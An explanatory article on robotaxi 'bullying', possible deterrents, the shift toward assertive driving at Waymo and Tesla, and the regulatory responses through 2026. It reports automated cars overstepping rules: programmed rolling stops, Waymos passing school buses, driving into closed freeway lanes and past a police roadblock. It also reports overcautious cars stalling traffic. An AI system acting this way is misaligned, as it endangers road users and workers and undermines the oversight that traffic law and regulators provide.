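On the bridge, the same two players met 20 times in a row, but a pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi may never meet that car again. As with random yielding, a rarer penalty has to be harsher. An 18-second wait offsets a gain of five seconds only if the chance of receiving it is above 28 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, the wait would have to last more than eight minutes.

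A fleet could raise that chance because its cars can share records of past encounters. Any robotaxi in the city could then punish someone who had bullied another one, provided it could recognize them. It could identify drivers by their license plates, at least when the same person always drives the car. For pedestrians, the fleet would need to run face recognition on everyone it passed to find the few it was looking for. Even then, it could punish only people who needed something from it, such as room to merge. A pedestrian held up by one robotaxi would also be unlikely to connect the delay with having stepped out in front of a different one days earlier.

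The car also has to be right about who was at fault. On the bridge, one car started noticeably closer, so it was clear whose turn it was. At a four-way stop, two drivers may arrive within half a second of each other and each sincerely believe they were first. Suppose that one encounter in a hundred is real bullying, about the rate at which people tested the shuttles in France and Greece, and that the software judges 95 percent of encounters correctly. In 10,000 encounters it would catch 95 of the 100 bullies but also accuse 495 innocent people, so about five in six of those it punished would have done nothing wrong. Some of them would probably retaliate. A known weakness of tit-for-tat is that a single mistake can set off a long series of reprisals when both players use it.

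A robotaxi that blocks a street for 18 seconds to punish someone who pushed in also delays its own passenger, who is paying for the ride, and everyone waiting behind it. If ten cars with 15 people in them are waiting, those people lose a total of four and a half minutes to punish someone for gaining five seconds. On the bridge there was no passenger and no queue, so the formula counted only the two players' payoffs. A maker could add everyone else's delay to the car's side of the formula, and blocking someone on a busy street would then almost never be worthwhile.

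Blocking people on purpose is probably illegal. California forbids driving so slowly that it obstructs normal traffic unless safety or the law requires it, and neither requires a car to punish a driver who pushes in. FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that since July 1, 2026, the state's police have been able to cite driverless-car companies for moving violations. State lawmakers have also been trying to stop robotaxis from blocking roads by accident. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a bill that, in its March 2026 version, would make operators move an obstructing vehicle within five minutes if it could still drive. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes penalties for cars that hold up emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. An 18-second block is far shorter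 than either limit, but a company would find it hard to defend a delay it had programmed.

The method is fast because the cars on the bridge take turns and every move has a certain outcome. Cooper and colleagues note that if players move at the same time, as they do on a street, or if chance affects the outcome, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast as the game grows. This limit may matter less than it sounds, since the punishment the method computed from 2.6 million positions was to drive slowly across the bridge, which a programmer could have written by hand.

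A robotaxi can penalize a driver who pushes in by withholding favors. Robotaxis, like human drivers, sometimes let people in when they don't have to, for example by leaving a gap for a car coming out of a driveway. Not doing this for a driver who had just pushed in would delay nobody else and break no rule. The penalty would be a few seconds at most, which might be enough when pushing in gains only a few seconds. It would still have to come soon enough for the driver to connect it with pushing in.

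### Leaving it to the police

Police and courts can impose much larger penalties than a car can, so they can deter people with a much smaller chance of a penalty. If people value their time at $20 an hour, saving five seconds is worth less than three cents to them, and a chance above 1 in 3,600 of a $100 fine outweighs it. The car only has to record what happened, without having to punish or recognize anyone, and a robotaxi records all the time because it uses cameras to drive.

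The recordings do lead to prosecutions. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism (San Francisco District Attorney, *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). They alleged that he had dived onto the hood of one Waymo and put a traffic cone on its sensors, damaged two others within half an hour, and stomped in the windshield of a fourth with a passenger inside. In an earlier case, the District Attorney charged another man with 17 counts for attacks over three days in June 2024. The cars' cameras had filmed each attack. The man pleaded not guilty. KQED reported that some of the cars had passengers and that Waymo was also trying to recover its losses.

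These cases offer little evidence that penalties deter attackers. Seventeen attacks in three days suggest that being on camera didn't worry the attacker, whoever it was. The man charged in 2025 was already on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved a damaged Waymo. A penalty that would easily deter an impatient pedestrian may not affect people who jump on windshields, because they aren't trying to save a few seconds.

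Attacks continued in 2026. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reported an arrest in July after a bystander filmed a man attacking a Waymo on Sunset Boulevard in the early afternoon. The same month, Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) described another attack in San Francisco that had left a passenger helpless inside the car. An arrest afterwards doesn't help a passenger during such an attack.

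In Denver, the evidence was good but the law didn't clearly cover the offense. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police suspect one man of egging Waymos about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026, sometimes after blocking them with his Toyota and traffic cones. They have video of him, and they traced the car to a company that leases vehicles to rideshare drivers. But the district attorney's office said in November that it didn't believe a crime had occurred, because the eggs had done no damage. Waymo disagrees because it has to take each car out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean it. Officials were still investigating in early December.

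All the charges in San Francisco were for damage, and someone who only makes a robotaxi stop causes none. In Denver, it isn't clear that even eggs and traffic cones amount to a crime, and stepping off the curb certainly doesn't. Since 2023, California police may stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only when there is an immediate danger of a collision, and a car that reliably brakes reduces that danger. The law therefore punishes rare attacks but mostly not the everyday pushing in that Millard-Ball predicted.

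### Laws written for driverless cars

Britain already made it an offense to endanger road users deliberately, for example by putting something dangerous in the road or interfering with a vehicle. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, adds a more serious offense for cases in which such conduct makes an automated vehicle break a traffic rule and kill or seriously injure somebody. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The new offense doesn't apply in Scotland.

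The same Act extends an older ban on tampering with a motor vehicle's mechanism, which now includes the equipment that lets a vehicle drive itself and the software inside it. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* dates the change to January 1, 2026. The ban would clearly cover altering a robotaxi's software. Putting a cone over its sensors might also count as tampering, though a court would have to decide.

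Neither rule covers a pedestrian who steps out and makes the car wait. The more serious offense applies only if somebody dies or is seriously injured, and stepping in front of a car isn't tampering with it. A legislature could make it an offense to delay an automated vehicle on purpose, but police would then have to distinguish bullies from people who were in a hurry or hadn't seen the car. Such a law would also give robotaxi companies a protection that cyclists and bus drivers don't have. Enforcing the existing right-of-way rules for everyone would be fairer, and the cameras could help with that too.

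### The cameras film everyone

The privacy objection is that a camera that can identify a vandal also films everyone else on the street and the people inside the car. Two incidents in 2026 show how far an operator may go with passengers. InsideEVs reports that Waymo staff told police they had seen a gun in a car carrying two 15-year-olds. The staff disabled the car and told the riders it was having trouble, which kept them inside until officers were in position. The gun was a toy that fires gel beads, and police released the teenagers to their parents. In the other case, the weapon was real, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun* indicates, and San Francisco police arrested the young riders.

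Most people would probably want the company to call the police about a loaded gun. The ruse is harder to accept, even if it kept the teenagers from running into armed officers. Lying to riders, even for a good reason, makes the operator's cars harder for all of them to read, because a passenger who hears that the car is having trouble can no longer be sure that this is true.

The strength of the objection depends on what data the company keeps. To give the police a recording of an attack, it only has to save a few minutes of video from one car after the event, much as a shop does after a robbery. To let the whole fleet punish people who once pushed in, it would have to identify pedestrians continuously and remember what each of them had done, which would be far out of proportion to the five seconds saved at a crosswalk.

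## Driving more firmly: how robotaxi operators have adjusted

At least one robotaxi operator has made its cars less ready to give way. A more assertive car still brakes for anybody in front of it, but it goes ahead more often when that means somebody else has to slow down or wait. No operator is known to have deployed cars programmed to collide at random or take revenge.

A robotaxi's assertiveness depends on how hard its software lets it make other drivers brake, how much weight it gives their delay relative to its own, how closely it follows, and how it predicts they will respond if it moves. Operators don't publish their settings for any of these, but traffic researchers publish theirs, and their models show what can be adjusted.

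### The safety limit and the politeness factor

The clearest example is MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane changes"), a lane-changing rule with a safety limit and an incentive test. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) use it in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* to make simulated drivers change lanes the way real ones do.

The safety limit protects the driver who will end up behind the car. The simulated driver may change lanes only if

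a′_n ≥ −b_safe

Here a′_n is the new follower's acceleration after the change, which is negative if the follower brakes, and b_safe is the hardest braking the car may force on the follower, usually about 4 meters per second squared, or a bit under half of what good brakes can do.

If the follower is going 5 meters per second faster than the car trying to change lanes, it has to brake at 5²/(2d) to lose that speed within a gap of d meters. A 15-meter gap requires gentle braking of 0.83 meters per second squared. A 5-meter gap requires 2.5, which is within the limit, but the following driver will notice it and probably resent it. At this speed difference, the limit rules out only gaps below about 3 meters.

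This arithmetic underestimates how hard the follower must brake, because it assumes the follower brakes instantly. People take about a second to react, during which the gap shrinks by 5 meters. With a 15-meter gap, the follower must then brake at 1.25 meters per second squared. A 5-meter gap is gone before the follower starts braking, so the cars collide unless the front car speeds up. Kesting and colleagues calculate the follower's braking with a fuller model, which includes the distance people like to keep. With its settings for a normal driver, a follower doing 50 kilometers an hour and closing at 5 meters per second needs a gap of about 26 meters to stay within the braking limit. A robotaxi that always waited for such a gap might wait a long time in a busy city. The drivers Alhuraish and colleagues studied typically left less than a third of that distance when they cut in front of a Waymo,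 though not all of them were slower than the Waymo.

The incentive test asks whether the change is worth making:

(a′_c − a_c) + p · [(a′_n − a_n) + (a′_o − a_o)] > Δa

The letters c, n and o stand for the car itself, its new follower and its old follower, and the prime marks acceleration after the lane change. The threshold Δa, typically 0.2, prevents lane changes for trivial gains. The politeness factor p sets how much the other two drivers' gains and losses count. At p = 0 the driver considers only their own gain, and at p = 1 they change lanes only if the total acceleration of the three cars increases. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020), which applies the rule to automated cars, also allows negative values of p, for a driver so aggressive that they count other people's braking as a gain.

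Imagine a robotaxi stuck behind a slow van. Moving over would let it accelerate by 1 meter per second squared more than it can now, and the driver behind it wouldn't be affected. Using the simple braking figures of 0.83 and 2.5, the left side of the incentive test comes out as follows:

| Politeness p | 15-meter gap | 5-meter gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, moves over | 1.00, moves over |
| 0.2 | 0.83, moves over | 0.50, moves over |
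| 0.5 | 0.58, moves over | −0.25, stays |
| 1 | 0.17, stays | −1.50, stays |

An operator who wants a firmer car could lower p or raise b_safe, but raising b_safe is riskier. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.2 makes the car take the 5-meter gap, so other drivers have to brake for it more often, but never harder than the existing limit allows. Raising b_safe lets the car make other drivers brake harder than before, and those drivers may be looking at their phones.

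Following distance also matters. Kesting and colleagues set the gap to the car ahead at 1.8 seconds for a timid driver, 1.5 for a normal one and 1.0 for an aggressive one. In steady traffic at 50 kilometers an hour, a lane carries about 1,400, 1,800 and 2,500 cars an hour at these settings, respectively, so a fleet of timid cars can slow a city down. But the aggressive driver's gap at that speed is 15 meters, less than the 19.7 meters the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula required in the earlier example.

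### Counting on the other driver to brake

A car can also become firmer because its software makes a better prediction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, dropped the assumption behind the freezing robot problem, that people will move as forecast whatever the machine does. Their car chooses its own movements u_R to maximize

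R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Here x is the state of the road, R_R scores the outcome for the robot car, and u_H* is the human driver's response to u_R. The car commits to a move and the human gives a best reply, the same leader-and-follower structure that Cooper and colleagues used for punishment on the one-lane bridge. To predict the reply, the researchers assumed that people roughly maximize their own score, based on things like staying clear of other cars and the road's edge. They estimated the weight of each from how people drove in a simulator.

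In a lane change, a planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle waits and merges behind, while Sadigh and colleagues' planner merges ahead because it predicts that the human will brake. Without being programmed with any of these tactics, the car also learned to straddle two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and to back up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first.

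Drivers differ in how attentive they are, so a later version of the software tests them. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go. The software is in effect rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver as well as for making progress. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) adds that the car gives up a merge if it detects that the other driver is distracted. Sadigh describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer, and her group's user studies support this. The safety claim holds only if the software can recognize a distracted driver.

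This kind of firmness can make a car more legible. The 2018 paper calls the driving of obstacle-avoiding cars "defensive and opaque", and a car that noses into a gap makes its intended path clearer than one that hangs back. But the planner also treats people the way Rojas treats Waymos at stop signs in Austin, going first because it has learned that they will brake rather than crash.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) tries to limit how far a car relies on other drivers to give way. It adds a courtesy term to the car's objective that measures how much its behavior inconveniences the other driver, much like the politeness factor in MOBIL. The same term helps explain how people drive in a large set of recorded trajectories, so a robot car with no courtesy would be more selfish than the drivers around it. Operators haven't disclosed how far their robotaxis count on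 other people to brake, or whether they use anything like a courtesy term.

### Waymo's change of manner

For years, Waymo's cars in San Francisco were known for yielding to other drivers. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that a Waymo would wait if it reached a stop sign at the same moment as another car, and would always let in a driver trying to get around a left-turning car. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown. One had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture.

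The change was visible by mid-2025. That June, the local news site SFist (2025) summarized a *San Francisco Chronicle* story in which William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took a reporter along to observe it. Riggs was seeing "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" from Waymos, which had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been testing such behavior, partly to get passengers to their destinations sooner.

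In December Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said the company needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

Residents had noticed the firmer driving. In September, Sophia Yen, a startup founder, was driving behind two Waymos in a two-lane tunnel when both changed lanes at the same time, in a zigzag. When Marc Schreiber was crossing in front of a Waymo at a crosswalk, it started to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end, and he guessed, correctly, that somebody had changed the programming. At a four-way stop in Pacific Heights, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they handle as well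 as an Uber driver, maybe better, though some of the gaps make her wince.

Ludwick's point about disruption clearly holds behind the furniture van, where everyone queuing behind the Waymo is stuck too. It is weaker at a four-way stop, where a car that promptly lets another go first mostly shifts the delay from one driver to another. There is a net loss of time only when both cars hesitate, which is the bottom right corner of the Chicken table. If each has four cars behind it and both hesitate for three seconds, ten cars lose half a minute in total. A Waymo could prevent this about as well by giving way at once as by going at once. The case for going first is mainly that the company's passengers are paying to get somewhere.

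However, *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) cites two studies in which a high politeness factor in automated cars improved both flow and safety in traffic shared with human drivers. Those results concern lane changes, where one driver's braking can spread backward through a line of traffic, so they don't contradict Ludwick on four-way stops and double-parked vans. They do count against any general rule that polite cars hold up traffic.

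Margines gave a different justification, based on legibility: "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". This is true in the sense that people expect drivers to go when it is their turn, and a Waymo that sits at a stop sign after its turn has come does confuse them. But what people expect of a Waymo depends on how Waymos have driven. Schreiber had learned that they wait, and the new behavior caught him off guard with the bumper a step away. A fleet that suddenly changes how it drives is for a while less predictable to the people who know it best, and Waymo could have reduced that risk by announcing the change beforehand.

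### Firm, or against the rules

Much of what residents described is legal. A car may take its turn promptly at a stop sign, pull away quickly on green, or move into a tight gap after signaling. The maker is only choosing not to make its passenger wait when the car is entitled to go. Other people can still reliably predict what these cars will do, because the right-of-way rules are public.

Other behavior breaks the rules. In September 2025 two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make a U-turn under a no-U-turn sign. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologized through the car's speaker. Another resident told Bindley of a friend who had seen a Waymo make a "California stop", slowing at an intersection without stopping. SFist noted that even the rolling start at a crosswalk is technically against the rules. According to Hogan, California banned Waymos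 from its freeways in November 2026 partly because one had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

Waymo says that it doesn't set out to break rules and that its cars are designed to come to a full stop. Ludwick said they are "designed to respect the rules of the road". In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley also reported the company's position that it had made the cars more assertive on purpose, but not so that they would bend rules. Waymo's claim may well be true of the U-turn, which could have been a missed sign. It is harder to reconcile with the rolling starts, since Margines told the *Chronicle* that Waymo had been testing humanlike behavior because following every law to the letter was slow.

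In Ludwick's example, two traffic rules conflict. Drivers may not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, human drivers go around it, and Waymos now do too. Few people would want the car to wait there. But once the maker decides which rule the car will break, other people can no longer predict from the rulebook what it will do, and an oncoming driver has to guess whether the Waymo behind the truck will pull out. A published rule would help most here, because the situation is common and the rule could be stated briefly.

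Even a setting that seems to affect only driving style can make a car break the law. Kesting and colleagues describe a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour, 50 meters from a light that turns amber. In their model, stopping requires braking at about 3.6 meters per second squared. The car stops if the programmer caps its braking at 4, but if the cap is 2, for a smooth ride, it drives on and reaches the line after 3.6 seconds. Where an amber light lasts three seconds, it crosses on red.

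### Other operators

For other companies, the evidence is thinner and mostly about too much caution. Fortune (2023) reported that San Francisco's transportation officials had received reports of 92 incidents involving Cruise's cars in the second half of 2022, mostly on the city's most dangerous streets or on streets with buses and streetcars. In an earlier case, a Cruise car ran over a hose that firefighters were using. City officials wrote to the state's regulator asking it to slow the expansion. Operators that want permits therefore have a reason to avoid getting in the way, besides their passengers' impatience.

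Residents of Wuhan criticized Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, for excessive caution, a complaint also made about Waymo's deference in San Francisco. Greater assertiveness wouldn't cure Zoox's sudden braking, because a car can push into gaps and still brake unnecessarily. Tesla offers gentler and firmer driving profiles in its supervised driver-assistance software, but these are weak evidence of how its robotaxis behave without a driver. Since none of these companies publishes its settings, and hardly any publish mileage, they can't be ranked by firmness.

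### What has happened to crashes

If firmer driving were much more dangerous, the crash figures should show it by now. The independent comparison by Teoh and colleagues stops at the end of 2024, so it covers only the earlier period. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives figures by city. Waymos crashed 76 percent less often than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent less often in San Francisco, but slightly more often in Austin, where the sample was small.

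Waymo's own figures run later. The company pools all its software versions, on the ground that smaller slices give less certain answers, so it doesn't report firm and deferential driving separately. But it has published totals through December 2025 and through June 2026, and subtracting one from the other gives a rough rate for the first half of 2026. These are the San Francisco figures for crashes with an injury:

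| | Through December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 53.5 million | 28.9 million |
| Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Human drivers in the same areas | 7.47 | 5.30 |
| Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 10% | 9% |

Waymo's rate fell by more than a third, but the human rate fell almost as much, so Waymo's record relative to human drivers hardly changed. The drop is therefore weak evidence that firmer driving is safer. Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, so the cars probably spent more of 2026 on easier streets, unless the company changed its method in between. The 2026 figure is also based on about 14 crashes, few enough that chance could have affected it, and the first column already includes at least half a year of firmer driving.

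After Schreiber's experience, one would worry most about pedestrians. Across all its cities, Waymo counts five pedestrian injury crashes through December 2025, compared with the 66 it would expect from human drivers. In the first half of 2026 it added two, compared with 27 expected. Front-to-rear injury crashes went from 44 percent below the human figure to 54 percent below it in the new miles. That would fit Margines' claim that assertive cars surprise people less, but crashes that followed from an earlier collision went from 69 percent below the human figure to only about 40 percent below it. With this many categories and this few crashes, some will move in each direction by chance.

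So firmer driving has not produced a visible rise in injuries. The figures can't show that it made the cars safer. Margines told the *Chronicle* that it did, citing company data that SFist had not seen. Crash data leave out near misses, hard braking by other drivers and pedestrians who jump back, which are the most likely harms of firmer driving.

### Whether it stopped people pushing in

Nobody seems to have measured whether firmer driving has reduced exploitation, and there is no public before-and-after study of traffic flow. The available evidence is anecdotal, and it shows that the cars still get stuck. In May 2026 a woman had to call 911 about two Waymos that blocked an intersection for 50 minutes, according to Motor1. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a machine-written summary,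 blames the cars' cautious programming for leaving them unable to escape their attackers, a problem that assertiveness at stop signs doesn't fix.

Driving more firmly should work best against people who take advantage of a robotaxi's hesitation. Rojas goes out of turn because Waymos wait longer than people do. If the Waymo moves as soon as its turn comes, she has to be in the intersection already to beat it, and she loses most of her advantage. Firmness does little about somebody who steps or steers into the car's path and forces it to yield. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* makes much the same argument about pedestrians as Millard-Ball, and that argument holds however quickly a robotaxi pulls away from a stop sign.

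Waymo already collects data that could help explain why drivers cut in closely in front of its cars. The small gaps that Alhuraish and colleagues found come from recordings made years before the cars began driving more firmly. If drivers cut in closely because they expected the cars to yield, the gaps should have grown in San Francisco since 2025. Otherwise, drivers probably just feel safe in front of Waymos, and firmer driving wouldn't change that.

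## How regulators have answered aggressive driving

Regulators can act on assertive driving once it breaks a traffic rule or endangers someone. In the United States, states write the traffic laws and decide who may drive, so a state can restrict a robotaxi company's permit. NHTSA, the federal agency, oversees the vehicles and can press a manufacturer to recall any that have a safety defect. A software recall is usually an update sent to the car, and companies have sometimes installed the update before filing the recall notice. A car that rolls through a stop sign can therefore both break state law and have a safety defect under federal law.

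### Designing a car to break a rule

In October 2020 Tesla gave some customers a "rolling stop" function as part of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. It let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the agency, the function worked only if the driver had switched it on, the car was already below that speed and visibility was good. It also required that the car detect no relevant moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, and that every road into the intersection have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

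Drivers turned on rolling stops by choosing a driving profile. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that they had to opt in to the "Assertive" profile, while The Drive reports that the "Average" profile allowed them too. According to CarExpert, Assertive also kept a shorter gap to the car ahead and changed lanes more often.

Tesla met NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the rolling-stop function, and on January 20 it decided to disable the function in all 53,822 cars that had the software. The recall was formally voluntary, and Tesla knew of no collision or injury that the rolling stop had caused. The notice says only that entering an intersection without a full stop may increase the risk of a collision. The remedy listed no change to the short gaps or the lane changes, so Tesla had to give up only the part of the profile that broke a law.

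Tesla could have argued that the function was harmless. A car moving at 5.6 miles an hour that reacts in half a second and brakes hard stops in less than two meters. Its cameras can also check both directions while it rolls, so it doesn't need the pause that human drivers do. But the conditions protected people only if the software detected them, and a full stop is a safeguard for when the software misses someone. The function also saved only a little over a second at moderate braking, plus however long the car would have stood still.

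The size of the fleet matters as well. If each of the 53,822 cars rolled through ten stop signs a day, and the software overlooked somebody in the intersection once in a million times, it would miss someone about every other day. Most of those people would probably get out of the way, but a regulator can reasonably be stricter about a behavior that a company has copied into every car than about the same behavior in one driver.

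### Who answers for the violation

In October 2025 Tesla introduced a bolder profile nicknamed "Mad Max", which social media users reported could exceed posted speed limits. Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*, reports that Tesla reposted a description of the car weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace". NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for information and that the human driver was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws.

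That is the usual legal position for a system that a person supervises, but it also applied to the rolling stop. One possible difference is that Tesla programmed the rolling stop to commit one particular violation, whereas a fast profile only makes speeding likely, and the driver can see the speed and slow the car down. NHTSA didn't draw this distinction, and its reply to the press left open whether a fast profile could be a defect.

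The agency had already opened a wider investigation, numbered PE25012, on October 7, 2025. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas and followed 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes six crashes in which a car entered an intersection against a red light. In at least some of these, the car seems to have stopped properly and then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. In other reports, cars moved into oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

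Since the driver is responsible, NHTSA is asking whether the software's moves can be so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision", which in effect means asking whether the car is predictable to the person inside it. For example, a driver approaching a red light at 50 kilometers an hour might expect a Tesla to start braking gently about 32 meters from the line. If it doesn't, and the driver takes a second to notice and react, 18 meters remain, and hard braking will still stop the car in time. If the driver takes a second and a half, only 11 meters remain, and stopping in time would require a deceleration of more than 8 meters per second squared, beyond ordinary hard braking. A driver who could see the car's plan earlier would have more time to react.

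NHTSA had 80 reports by the time it sent Tesla a long list of questions in December. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for every warning the system gives when it does something that may break a traffic law. For each crash, Tesla must say whether an attentive driver could have intervened and give a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla said it had 8,313 records left to review by hand and could do about 300 a day. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that NHTSA extended the deadline twice, the second time to March 9, 2026, for crash data and video. When NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into how the system handles poor visibility that March, Electrek described PE25012 as still running. PE25012 was then still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation.

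NHTSA's answer about the driver doesn't work for a robotaxi. On September 23, 2026, the agency received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), dated October 9, opens a review to decide whether to grant the petition. It estimates that 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists no crashes. NHTSA is far from making a finding, but if the videos show what the petitioner alleges, Tesla would have to explain a choice or a mistake in its own software and could not attribute the speeding to a driver's choice of profile.

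When San Bruno officers stopped a Waymo after its illegal U-turn in 2025, they had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to cite the company instead. A few citations would have little effect on an operator with thousands of cars, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits those cars need. The state's strongest measure against Waymo this year was a permit change that banned its cars from California freeways.

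### A car that was trying not to be in the way

Waymo had received citations elsewhere before that, for driving past school buses. American drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025 some Waymos stopped, or began to, and then went on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, gives the sequence:

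| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what others will do; most of the fleet gets it in mid-September |
| September 22 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is back in |
| September 25 to November 14 | Police and other authorities issue 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
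| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| October 30 | A company safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | All 3,067 affected systems get the fix |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |

The cause was almost the opposite of aggression. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. After the August update, the software could classify a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as impeding it, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this before the update's new predictions triggered it. Waymo's fix stopped the software from ranking "don't impede" above "stay stopped for the bus".

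No collision resulted. Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The report doesn't give those figures, but evidently they didn't persuade the board that a recall was unnecessary.

The fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, covering nearly 3,000 cars, because most of the violations the agency knew about had happened after the update. A parent who read the 2025 report would have expected Waymos to wait for school buses from then on, and could have been wrong, because a published rule protects people only if the car follows it.

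### The freeway ban

A similar mistake in priorities may have led Waymos into freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo paused freeway driving, updated 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on June 25.

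The incursions started again in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight cases of Waymos in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company changed its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three Waymos drove into a coned-off part of US 101 near Burlingame.

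The other incident behind the ban involved a police traffic break. Hogan explains that highway patrol cars sometimes turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, which clears the road ahead for people removing debris or dealing with a crash. A Waymo tried to pass one on Interstate 280, driving briefly on the shoulder until the police blocked it.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. A spokesperson told KQED that the traffic break had also contributed (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The restriction covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other cities too, but it still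 plans to test on highways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

The DMV's stated grounds for the ban are construction zones and the traffic break, not assertive driving. Although passing a police roadblock may look aggressive, Hogan guesses that the software couldn't interpret an unfamiliar situation. The ban will end only when Waymo has proved that its cars detect hazards such as roadworks and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Yielding more to other drivers wouldn't meet that condition if the cars still couldn't detect lane closures.

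The ban doesn't rest on a comparison with human drivers either, who also stray into work zones. There were eleven incidents in about six weeks, but without the number of freeway miles driven, we can't tell whether Waymos entered work zones more often than people do. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt. The DMV was more concerned that the incursions had resumed after earlier restrictions and corrections. Road workers behind a row of cones have little protection if drivers don't stay out.

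### Obeying whoever gives the signal

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet, so the cars are staying off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision that happened after a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this second recall on November 6.

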